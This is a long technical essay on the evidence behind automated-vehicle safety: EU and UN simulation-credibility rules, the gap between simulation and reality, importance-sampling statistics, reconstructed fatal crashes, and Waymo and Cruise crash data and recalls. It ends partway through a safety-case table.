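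The EU's rules on when a simulator may count as evidence are in a part of Annex III that the European Commission left unchanged when it amended the regulation in March 2026. The manufacturer has to describe what it will use the simulator for, which assumptions it made and where the model stops being reliable. It must also justify accepting the remaining difference between simulation and reality for the test in question. The assessment defines an "envelope" within which the simulator may be used as evidence. For example, a braking model checked only on dry asphalt should not be used to support a claim about wet roads.

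Validation means comparing the simulator with physical measurements. The European Commission's examples include how often a sensor detects an object, how positions and speeds change over time, and when the car starts to brake. The manufacturer chooses the measures and accuracy thresholds, then shows that the simulator meets them. It can validate the sensor, vehicle and environment models separately, together, or both. It also has to check the code, estimate numerical errors, and find out which inputs affect the result most.

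Some uncertainty will remain, and the manufacturer has to work out how it affects the results and add safety margins where needed. Suppose the tests leave an uncertainty of 0.5 m/s² in the braking and 0.1 seconds in the reaction time. In the worst case, the car needs 20.3 m instead of 18 m at the same closing speed. A cautious manufacturer would count every simulated cut-in below 20.3 m as a possible collision.

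The remaining requirements cover how the manufacturer manages its tools and staff. It must keep every version of the simulator that produced data for certification and be able to trace each result to its version. It must also document the training of everyone who validates or uses the simulator. All this goes into a "simulation handbook". The authority assesses the handbook and may check it with physical tests, and it may never grant approval based on simulation alone.

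The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the simulator to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside the validated scope. Nobody can prove that this requirement is met, because a sample of physical tests can only make it plausible. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) has a thirty-page appendix on credibility, but manufacturers may follow other methods.

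The UN rules are similar. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, an article by London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, summarises the draft global text. Manufacturers must document assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and must explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. The quality of the simulation should be proportionate to the risk, and the draft sets no fixed level of fidelity.

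### Too much detail or too little

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the UN draft is detailed about staff but vague about how much validation is enough. It objects partly on legal grounds, arguing that the 1998 agreement provides for performance requirements and test procedures, not rules about individual employees' qualifications. It also expects high costs without a matching safety benefit, and would prefer requirements that scale with risk and do not regulate internal processes.

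Staff competence matters because an analyst who does not know that the tyre model came from dry-road tests can misuse an accurate simulator. But a training record is only indirect evidence that the analyst knows this. The EU text also seems to bar the authority from overriding the manufacturer's judgement of its staff (the sentence is garbled), so the authority may do little more than check that the files exist.

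Setting the missing threshold is harder than the complaint suggests. As London points out, a simulation's accuracy depends on how it is configured, which makes two toolchains difficult to compare, and an industry group is still working on standard measures. The adopted Regulation No. 185 makes the manufacturer responsible for justifying its test coverage. According to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, the safety case must state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" used to judge whether the tests cover the ODD reasonably well. Assessors then check whether the simulation, track and road tests together provide enough coverage.

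A blind test would address both halves of the Alliance's complaint. The authority would pick, say, twenty cut-ins, and the manufacturer would predict the smallest gap in each, with error bounds, before anyone drove them on a track. Good predictions would show that the tool works and the team is competent, regardless of their certificates. The EU rules already allow the authority to run physical tests of the toolchain, so this would need no new powers.

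A virtual confirmatory test would be much weaker. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed an explanation in April 2026 under which confirmatory testing for UN approval may take place in simulation, within the toolchain's scope and capability. If the authority uses the manufacturer's simulator, it can find a bad scenario that the manufacturer left out, but its test will reproduce any error in how the simulator models the brakes or sensors. The rules may still change, because a Commission paper of October 2026 lists existing testing provisions that need further consideration, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

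Carmakers already have to produce similar documentation for driver assistance systems. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, in the version published by the European Commission, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains, even though a human remains responsible for driving those cars. A weaker requirement for vehicles with no driver would be hard to justify.

### Replaying simulated failures on a track

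*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The team included LG, whose simulator it used, and the motoring association AAA. The engineers scanned part of the site with lasers and cameras to build a digital copy. In the test scenario, an automated car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on.

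The pedestrian always walked at 1 m/s in a straight line. The search varied only when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The search used Scenic to describe the scenario and VerifAI to sample and score the runs. The team then grouped the safe and unsafe results, picked representative cases and repeated them on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

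Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one run the car hit the dummy. The search was therefore a good way to choose track tests, since the team would have been very unlikely to find a collision by picking timings at random. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. But the other one in fifteen were unsafe, and missing these is a more worrying error than predicting failures that do not recur on the track.

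These percentages are consistent with 5 runs out of 8 and 14 out of 15. With samples that small, the true share of simulated failures that recur could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths. The experiment also covers only one manoeuvre at one site, at speeds under 30 mph, so the 62.5% can't be used to predict how many failures from other simulators would recur, let alone failures in motorway cut-ins.

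Some verdicts changed because the track was harder to control than the simulator, so the same test case could produce different runs. The overall movements looked similar in simulation and on the track, but the car's path and its smallest distance from the pedestrian differed. Even repeated simulations of the same case varied somewhat, because the driving software did not always respond identically. A case that passes by a margin of only a few centimetres can therefore fail when repeated.

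The EU rules require manufacturers to be able to re-run random models in the simulator with identical results, but the variation that Fremont and colleagues describe came from the driving software itself. The problem may be worse for end-to-end systems, whose reproducibility Japan raised as a concern at the UN in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The practical answer is to run each critical case many times and report how often the vehicle fails.

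Later research has tried to find the source of the mismatch. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared real driving with three substitutes: pure simulation, a physical vehicle connected to a simulated world, and mixed reality, which combines physical and virtual surroundings. Only mixed reality reproduced the failures of real driving, and it did better than the other two on every measure. Connecting a real vehicle to a simulated world was not enough, which suggests that an accurate model of the brakes will not make up for unrealistic sensor data. A developer can add the real sensors' delay to the simulation, but only after measuring it.

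A mapping of this research, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), warns that a simulator more benign than reality creates false confidence. Developers will notice a false alarm when they try to reproduce it, but a failure that the simulator missed gives them nothing to reproduce. Track tests should therefore repeat many scenarios that the vehicle passed in simulation, especially those it passed narrowly, as well as the worst simulated crashes.

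Comparisons between two runs in the same simulator are easier to defend than absolute results. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, pairs each unusual scenario with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, so the difference in performance comes from the deliberate change. *Fail2Drive* does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads. If the simulated brakes are slightly better than real ones in both runs, a large drop in performance between the runs is still informative, but the collision rate from either run would be too low.

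### A hit rate is not a failure rate

Even with a perfect simulator, search results would not give an estimate of risk. The small search for violations of the 2 m rule found one in four runs, while random sampling from the same ranges would find one in about 53. Neither number shows how often violations would occur in traffic, because the tester chose the ranges and the optimiser concentrated on the most dangerous part of them.

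To see how much the numbers can differ, suppose that all cut-ins in traffic have gaps and closing speeds within the search ranges, but only one in 100,000 combines a gap of 15 to 20 m with a closing speed of 7 to 12 m/s. Every violation falls within those two narrower ranges. If the cut-ins there are evenly spread, about a fifth of them break the rule.

| How the cut-ins are chosen | Share that break the 2 m rule |
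|---|---|
| By the optimiser, up to its first success | 25% |
| Evenly from the tester's ranges | 1.9% |
| As they occur in the assumed traffic | 0.0002%, or two in a million |

The planner is the same in every row. Readers can therefore learn very little about the danger to the public, as opposed to the search, from a headline such as "the car failed a quarter of its tests".

If the developer draws cut-ins at random in the proportions in which they occur in traffic, the results can be used to estimate the collision rate. If three million such runs produce no collision, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in a million per cut-in, by the same calculation that gave a limit of about 0.3% for 1,000 random runs. Three million collision-free runs chosen by an optimiser give no such bound, because how often the optimiser picks a cut-in has no known relation to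 how often that cut-in occurs in traffic.

It is still of some value to know that the optimiser found no collision. A collision that occurs once in five million cut-ins would probably not appear in the random sample, but a good search might find it in an hour. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each meet two cut-ins a day, it would happen every 25 days on average. A developer who has only the random sample could miss a defect that is easy to repair.

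The random runs are practical in simulation. If each lasts 20 seconds, three million of them take 16,700 hours of simulated driving, or about 17 hours on 1,000 computers running at normal speed. Encountering three million cut-ins on the road, at one per hour, would take three million hours of driving.

The bound per cut-in must still be converted into a risk per hour. Suppose a car meets one cut-in per hour and one collision in 100 is fatal (both values are illustrative). The bound then allows one death per 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is a tenth of the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ per hour for all causes, but it is ten times too high if the manufacturer has allotted only 1% of the total to cut-ins. To meet that allotment, the manufacturer would need 30 million clean runs.

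All of this applies only to the simulated car. If the simulator wrongly passes one cut-in in 100,000, the real collision rate could be ten times the bound, however many runs the developer adds. Track tests cannot rule out an error that rare either, because that would take about 300,000 random cut-ins without a single wrong pass. The manufacturer therefore has to rely on validated models of the brakes, tyres and sensors, and count a run as a pass only if the margin exceeds the models' known errors.

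### Importance sampling and accelerated testing

Importance sampling combines the efficiency of a search with a valid estimate of the rate. The developer deliberately draws dangerous cut-ins more often than they occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of a cut-in *x* in traffic and *g*(*x*) its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate from *N* runs is

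p ≈ (1/N) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over all runs that fail

In the traffic assumed above, the dangerous corner contains one cut-in in 100,000. Suppose the developer draws half of 10,000 runs from that corner and the other half from the rest of traffic. Cut-ins from the corner are then 50,000 times as common in the simulation as in traffic, so each failure among them counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. About 1,000 of the 5,000 runs from the corner will fail. Their weights add up to 0.02, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct failure rate of two in a million, with a random error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need about 550 million runs for the same precision.

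Researchers often call this idea accelerated evaluation or accelerated testing when they apply it to vehicles. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2017) used recorded lane changes from a large field trial in Michigan. It skewed the distribution towards risky cut-ins and estimated how often a modelled automated car would have conflicts, crashes and injuries. The study reported that 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenges as about 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving.

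O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, tested a complete learned system on a simulated motorway and needed 2 to 20 times fewer runs than with ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling needs more runs when failures are rarer, so the same technique gives a larger reduction if the car is safer or the definition of failure is stricter. A smaller reduction therefore does not mean that a method is worse.

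In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to traffic with many cars. The surrounding vehicles drive normally most of the time, and a neural network controls when one of them does something dangerous. They trained the network only on the critical moments. They also put a physical automated car on test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reported that evaluation became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

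These gains apply only to failures in situations where the developer thought to look for them. In the example, none of the 5,000 runs drawn from ordinary traffic failed. By themselves, those runs show only that fewer than about 600 in a million ordinary cut-ins end in failure, a limit 300 times the estimated total. If the planner also fails in some unremarkable situation, such as a cut-in by a car towing a trailer, the developer could report two in a million with a small margin of error and be badly wrong. To bound such failures at one in a million, the developer would again need three million ordinary runs.

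A falsifier can help estimate risk because its counterexamples show where to sample more heavily. The developer can first search for failures with several methods, then draw random cut-ins around each kind of failure found and from the rest of traffic. The search does not measure how probable the failures are, but it makes the later estimate less likely to miss an important kind of failure.

### Where the traffic figures come from

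The weights are only as accurate as the traffic model. If the model puts one cut-in in 100,000 in the dangerous corner but the true share is one in 10,000, the true failure rate is 20 in a million instead of two. The simulations would still give the same results, and the reported random error would still be 3%.

Recorded data contain few rare cut-ins, so their frequency is hard to estimate. Suppose the developer recorded 100,000 cut-ins and found exactly one in the corner. The 95% range for the true frequency runs from about one in four million to one in 18,000. The planner's failure rate could then be anything from one in 20 million to one in 90,000. Researchers usually narrow this range by fitting a smooth curve to the common cut-ins and extending it to the rare ones, but the estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A safety case should show how the estimate changes under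 several plausible curves.

Traffic recorded in one place may not represent traffic elsewhere. A motorway with short slip roads will have more tight cut-ins than one with long slip roads, and rain changes the gaps between vehicles and how they brake. A model that treats fast approaches and short gaps as independent can also underestimate how often they occur together, even if it matches the recorded distribution of each one exactly.

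The planner also changes the traffic around the car. Long gaps invite cut-ins, and some drivers may cut in carelessly because they expect the automated car to yield. Data about cut-ins ahead of human drivers would then understate how many the automated car will face. The developer can correct for this once the cars have driven enough on public roads, so the first estimate should be provisional.

### Re-running real crashes

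Developers can avoid part of the traffic problem by starting with real crashes. They reconstruct each crash from police records, replace one vehicle with a simulated automated car, and see whether the collision still occurs.

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) simulated reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Where possible, they put Waymo's system in each role, which gave 91 simulations. In 52 of them, the system replaced the road user who started the conflict, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it had to respond to somebody else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. The other three, in which another vehicle struck the Waymo car from behind, hardly changed.

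The perfect score in the first group is less impressive than it looks. Many people who start fatal crashes are speeding, drunk or running a red light. An average driver in their place would avoid most of these crashes, because an average driver rarely does those things at any given junction. American drivers are involved in only a little over one death per 100 million miles. A system with the same fatality rate that failed at different times and places could therefore avoid nearly every reconstructed crash in which it replaced the driver who started it.

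The responding role is a better test of the planner, because the other road user creates the danger regardless of who or what is driving the second car. The planner's performance still has to be compared with a reference driver's, which Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) supplied in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions*. Their reference driver, called NIEON, is not impaired and always has its eyes on the conflict. It starts with an expectation of what the other road user will do and reacts when enough evidence has built up against that expectation. Its response time therefore varies, unlike that of the first driver model in UN Regulation No. 157, and is shorter when a situation changes abruptly.

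In the responding role, the reference driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%. From the simulated impacts, Waymo's researchers also estimated that the reference driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and Waymo's system by 93%. The reference driver is a demanding benchmark because it always watches the right spot, which no real person does.

The comparison also covers only 16 crashes. The percentages correspond to 10 collisions avoided by the reference driver and 12 by Waymo's system. If the system avoided the same ten as the reference driver and two more, an equally good driver that differed from the reference driver on two crashes would do as well by chance a quarter of the time. The study supports the claim that Waymo's system was at least in the same range as a very attentive human in these crashes, but it is weak evidence that the system was better.

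Waymo researchers wrote both papers using the company's simulator and software, so outsiders cannot repeat the runs. They published their methods in enough detail for others to question the reference driver and the reconstructions. But police records often leave speeds and timing uncertain, and the other simulated road user usually follows its original path even if a real driver would have reacted to the automated car. The results may not apply to other places or to Waymo's current software, because Chandler has wide suburban roads and little rain, and the software has changed a great deal since.

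*What Humanlike Errors Do Autonomous Vehicles Need to Avoid to Maximize Safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, estimates how many crashes automated cars could prevent, without using any company's software. It classifies the driver errors behind more than 5,000 crashes in a US government sample. Automated cars that only eliminated errors of perception and incapacity, such as distraction or falling asleep, would have prevented about a third of the crashes. Errors of planning and deciding, including speeding and illegal manoeuvres, contributed to about 40%. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether designers let the cars drive as fast and accept gaps as small as people do.

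Neither approach can measure the crashes that automation adds. The samples contain only crashes of human-driven vehicles, so none began with a planner that lost its history after a failed lane change or did not recognise a stopped school bus. A system could avoid every crash in the samples and still be dangerous if it caused enough new ones.

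## What test tracks and public roads show

Testers have to drive the real vehicle, first on a closed track and then in traffic, to find the crashes that only an automated car would have.

### Track tests for approval

The European Commission's list of approval tests includes seven track tests. The car must keep its lane, change lanes, avoid people and objects in its path, follow another vehicle, and cope with both a cut-in and a "cut-out", in which the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals something stationary. It must also not brake hard for an object it could safely drive over. This last test identifies planners that are too cautious. On public roads, authorities test how the car handles road layouts, national traffic rules and parking.

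The European Commission specifies what the tester must vary in the cut-in test but leaves the values open. Some of the collisions must be avoidable and others unavoidable. The vehicle cutting in must hold its speed in some runs and accelerate or slow down in others, and it must move across at different sideways speeds. The tests must include cars, motorcycles and bicycles, though the motorcycle test depends on a dummy that is safe to use. With two sideways speeds, covering every combination would take 36 runs, but the regulation does not require this.

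If the car passed all 36 runs, and the tester had drawn them at random from real traffic, the result would show with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 8% of cut-ins. That bound is far weaker than the one in a million targeted in simulation. Because the tester chose the runs by hand, even the 8% bound does not apply to real traffic.

A few dozen runs are much better at checking a specific claim, because each run produces measurements as well as a pass or a fail. If ten hard stops have an average deceleration of 6.0 m/s² and typically differ from that by 0.1, the true average is almost certainly between 5.9 and 6.1. That is enough to confirm the simulator's braking figure, at least for that surface. A single bad run can also refute a claim. For example, one crash above the UN threshold on the track disproves a developer's claim that the car avoids every collision above it.

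The value of a track test depends partly on whether the manufacturer knew the scenarios in advance. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE proposed that assessors under the UN rules could ask for evidence on situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and vary the scenarios it had already tested, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An authority would probably learn more from a few unannounced runs than from repeating the published ones.

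### How many miles a death rate needs

Only road driving can measure how often a car crashes in real traffic, but deaths are so rare that the necessary distances are enormous. Take a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate in the mid-2010s. If a fleet were exactly that dangerous, its chance of driving *m* miles without a death would be

e^(−1.09 × *m* / 100,000,000)

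This falls to 5% when *m* is about 275 million. A fleet that covers 275 million miles without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no worse than the benchmark. (The formula treats every death as a separate event. Some crashes kill several people, so the true requirement is slightly higher.)

Even a fleet twice as safe as the benchmark has only a 22% chance of passing the test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. After one death the requirement rises to 435 million miles, and after two to 578 million. Showing that a fleet is safer than the benchmark, rather than just no worse, can take far more miles. If automated cars killed 20% fewer people per mile, a fleet would need to drive about 13 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement.

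Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its fleet was already covering more than 4 million miles a week when Waymo published an earlier update, so it must have passed 275 million within days. But those miles include a fatal crash in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The planner could hardly have prevented the death, but a death rate that counts crashes regardless of fault has to include it.

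The benchmark is also a poor match because it covers rural highways and motorways, while Waymo publishes its comparisons for city streets. Police data in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) imply about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles on ordinary roads in the areas where Waymo operated. This rate is higher than the benchmark partly because it counts a fatal crash between two cars once for each driver. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements over Waymo's mileage. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities, and it does not report them separately.

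### Waymo's record and an independent check

Less severe crashes are now common enough to compare. Waymo's own analysis covers five metropolitan areas and counts crashes regardless of fault. A study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) covers an earlier and much smaller part of the record.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
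| Miles without a driver | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% fewer crashes (about 85–99%) | Not compared separately |
| Any injury | 82% fewer (about 79–85%) | 81% fewer (68–89%) |
| Airbag deployment | 82% fewer | Not compared separately |
| All crashes a person would report to police | Not a headline result | 68% fewer (60–75%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Waymo's ranges follow from its crash counts if the human benchmark is treated as exact. The serious-injury result is based on about three crashes, where 58 were expected. Although three is a small count, chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap.

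Waymo compares the crash reports it must file with NHTSA against police records of human crashes. It limits both to surface streets and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and the data are public, but the company's own researchers chose how to make the comparison.

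Teoh and colleagues dealt with under-reporting differently, by counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or did not involve automated driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that only 22% qualified, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, and they still depended on Waymo for the mileage. For seven of the 64 crashes, it is unknown whether anyone was injured. If all seven had injured somebody, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 72% instead of 81%.

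Some of the reduction has nothing to do with driving, because the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes and there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which they deployed fell by much the same percentage. That is a good answer, but it does not separate the planner's effect from that of quick sensors or a modern car.

The types of crash reveal more about the planner. Waymo's analysis found 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below that of human drivers, but the interval for that estimate includes no difference. Either a planner that brakes abruptly or an inattentive driver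 behind could cause such crashes, and the totals cannot distinguish the two causes.

Teoh and colleagues recorded only three crashes with cyclists. The estimated rate was 19% higher than for human drivers, but the interval ran from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high, too wide to show which rate is higher. Waymo's larger dataset has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

### How much depends on the benchmark

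The two studies agree closely on injuries but treat San Francisco differently. The table gives injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. The middle column removes Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes.

| | Waymo's benchmark | Without the allowance | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

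Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the two benchmarks are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is still more than three times as high in San Francisco. This is likely because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense districts that its cars serve. Waymo's approach is probably fairer, since dense districts have more crashes per mile, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen. With the lower benchmark and the same allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's rate in San Francisco would be 64% below the human one instead of 90%.

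In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. The figure is the difference between about 1,024 expected injury crashes and 183 actual ones, so it is an estimate of crashes avoided, not a count of people. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the difference would be a little over 500, which is still impressive.

Other critics object to the standard of comparison. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline and suggested that San Francisco's smaller reduction might reflect inconsistent police reporting. As with the EU's benchmark, beating average drivers does not show that a car drives as well as a competent and careful one. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe". Waymo would like to compare its cars with attentive drivers, but nobody records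 how many miles people drive while attentive.

Quartz (2026) reports the objection that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. This objection matters more for applying the result elsewhere than for the comparison itself, because the benchmark comes from the same cities.

### Operators that publish no mileage

Other companies have no comparable rate, because American rules require operators to report crashes but not miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted the crashes that a person would have reported to the police: 89 involving Waymo vehicles (including those with a human supervisor), 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving all other companies. Zoox may have had fewer crashes because it drove much less, so its lower count does not establish that it is safer.

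The descriptions do allow some comparison of what happened in each crash. Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated vehicle was or may have been the main contributor in nine (22%) of the driverless Cruise crashes they considered reportable, and in ten (16%) of the Waymo ones. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), IIHS also argues that fragmented American data makes accurate comparisons difficult. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and location, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. This seems to be the easiest improvement available in the field, because the companies already have the numbers. Without them, a regulator can't tell whether a rise in crashes comes from more driving or worse driving.

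### When the chosen manoeuvre was the problem

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The Cruise car's software then classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues say the manoeuvre probably injured her further.

The system misclassified the collision, and the planner pulled over, which is a reasonable response to a minor bump, when the safe choice was to stay still. A test that ends at impact, as the simulated cut-ins did, provides no evidence about this decision. A low collision rate would not have revealed the mistake either, because it happened after the collision.

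California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise never resumed its driverless service. The company recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the car would remain stationary in similar cases. In 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, and required it to submit a corrective plan and further reports on its operations.

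In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses that were still signalling, because the planner treated the required stop as one it could finish before the signals ended. Crash statistics missed the problem, and Waymo's injury figures looked excellent throughout, because passing a bus illegally usually hits nobody. Much of the evidence came from cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas.

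The law here is unusually easy to formalise: once the car has stopped, its speed must stay at zero while the bus is signalling. A search in simulation could have looked for violations if the scenarios had included school buses and their signals. Because the violations continued after the recall, NHTSA opened its investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, and Waymo needs fresh evidence that the new software works.

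The largest case of 2026 involved cars that drove through freeway construction zones at speed. Claims Journal reported in July that Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service. California's ban on freeway driving and the November recall over closed freeway lanes came later.

The planner wrongly continued at speed when it should have slowed down or taken another route, though the published account does not establish whether it had recognised the construction zone. Waymo's comparison with human drivers could not have revealed this problem beforehand because it excludes freeways, where the company says it has too few miles for a statistical comparison. Its 271 million miles therefore provide almost no evidence about a closed lane on a freeway, although they are strong evidence about injury crashes on city streets.

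A frightening crash can happen without a bad manoeuvre. Teoh and colleagues mention that the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. To decide whether the planner was at fault, investigators would have to establish when the child became visible and what speed a careful driver would have chosen before that.

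### Warnings before a crash

Safety performance indicators could reveal some of these problems earlier. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators count possible precursors, such as near misses, traffic violations or very short following distances. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research company TRL, argues that a single measure drawn from traffic safety statistics is insufficient and that regulators need both kinds of indicator.

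Leading indicators are useful because they accumulate quickly. The fleet in the earlier example meets 200,000 cut-ins a day and has one collision every 25 days. If one cut-in in 1,000 leads to harsh braking, the operator would record about 200 cases a day. If a new fault raised both rates by half, the operator would clearly see the extra braking by the next day, but would need many months to distinguish the extra collisions from chance.

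But someone has to show that the indicator is related to crashes. The European Commission's October 2026 test used SHRP2, a collection of recordings of people driving their own cars in the United States. The recordings include speed and acceleration ten times a second, according to the data dictionary in *SynSHRP2* (2025). The least severe crash category is low-risk tyre strikes, so a "crash" in these data may not be what most people would call one.

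GlobalAutoRegs records that the test covered 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, and that headway (the distance to the vehicle ahead) scored 0.883 and time to collision (TTC) scored 0.832 for separating crashes from normal driving. If we assume that each measure follows a bell curve of the same width in crashes and in normal driving, a headway alarm set to catch 80% of crashes would also go off in 20% of normal driving, and a TTC alarm set to catch the same share would go off in 30%.

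If one in 100,000 stretches of driving contains a crash, a million stretches contain ten. The headway alarm would catch eight of them and give about 200,000 false alarms. That is too many for an engineer to review one by one, so the measure is better suited to comparing software versions.

Headway may have scored better because TTC does not capture the danger between cars travelling at the same speed. If an automated car follows 10 m behind another and both are doing 30 m/s, the gap is not closing, so the TTC is infinite. But such a short headway is dangerous because the car in front may brake.

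The result comes from human drivers and may not apply to a planner. People who follow closely may also be distracted or impatient, which would strengthen the link between headway and crashes. An automated car that reacts in 0.35 seconds could follow more closely with less risk. Measuring headway also would not have detected a car that drags a pedestrian or drives on too early after stopping for a school bus. Those failures need their own indicators, such as movement after hitting a person, or the share of school-bus stops that the car ends too soon.

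An operator can also improve an indicator without improving safety. If engineers tune the planner to brake less harshly, the harsh-braking count will fall even if the car now leaves smaller gaps, so a sensible operator would track both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal for the UN guidance lists SAE documents on driving metrics and data logging as resources. Using them would save each manufacturer from inventing its own definitions.

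### New software and old miles

Every mile in a fleet's record was driven with a particular version of the software. After an update, the old miles are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it behaves like the old one. Correcting a map label may change almost nothing, but a retrained neural network may handle most traffic as before and still respond differently to a rare cut-in.

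Waymo combines data from all its software releases in its published comparison. Waymo says that splitting the mileage would reduce statistical power, and that recent miles carry more weight anyway because the fleet has grown. Combining them is reasonable for estimating the overall effect of the service so far, but it is a poor way to find out whether a recent update made the cars worse.

Suppose a release stays in use for six weeks and covers 24 million miles. At Waymo's current rate, it would have about 16 injury crashes. If the update doubled the rate, there would be about 32, which should worry anyone who looked at that release separately. Adding those crashes to the whole record, however, would reduce Waymo's advantage over human drivers only from 82% to 81%.

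At 4 million miles a week, a single software release would take about 16 months to drive 275 million miles without a death. A company that updates its software every few weeks therefore cannot establish a death rate for the version now on the road. It has to use evidence from older versions, less severe crashes and tests, and explain why each is still relevant.

The vehicles and roads also change. Waymo now carries passengers in more than ten cities, but its comparison covers only five areas. In July 2026 it announced supervised driving with a new Hyundai model. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations. A planner that has learned which gaps people accept in Phoenix might misjudge which gaps they accept in Houston.

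In October 2026 the Netherlands presented an idea for handling frequent updates under the UN rules. A manufacturer would run an "AI management system" with controls on data, model changes, testing and monitoring, and would not need a new approval for each updated model, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Repeating a full approval every six weeks would be impractical, so something like this may be necessary. But the approval would then depend more on the manufacturer's own comparison of the old and new planners.

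That comparison should include the same simulated scenarios for both versions, checks for the failures that earlier updates were supposed to fix, and a limited release before the whole fleet is updated. A clean result from the first few cars mainly rules out frequent problems. A fault that appears once in 10 million miles would probably not show up in a trial of 1 million miles, but at Waymo's scale it would appear on public roads about every two and a half weeks after the full release.

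## Putting specifications and search results into a safety case

A developer may have a formal rule for cut-ins, a list of simulated failures and an estimated collision rate, but an assessor also needs an argument that connects them. Suppose the developer's car drives on motorways, and one branch of its safety case has this top claim: within its ODD, the vehicle avoids every cut-in collision that a competent and careful driver would avoid. Seven smaller claims support it:

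| Supporting claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification captures the human standard | A formula or reference driver, compared with recorded drivers | It excuses collisions that ordinary drivers avoid | Verdicts from several models, and from driving examiners on sample scenes |
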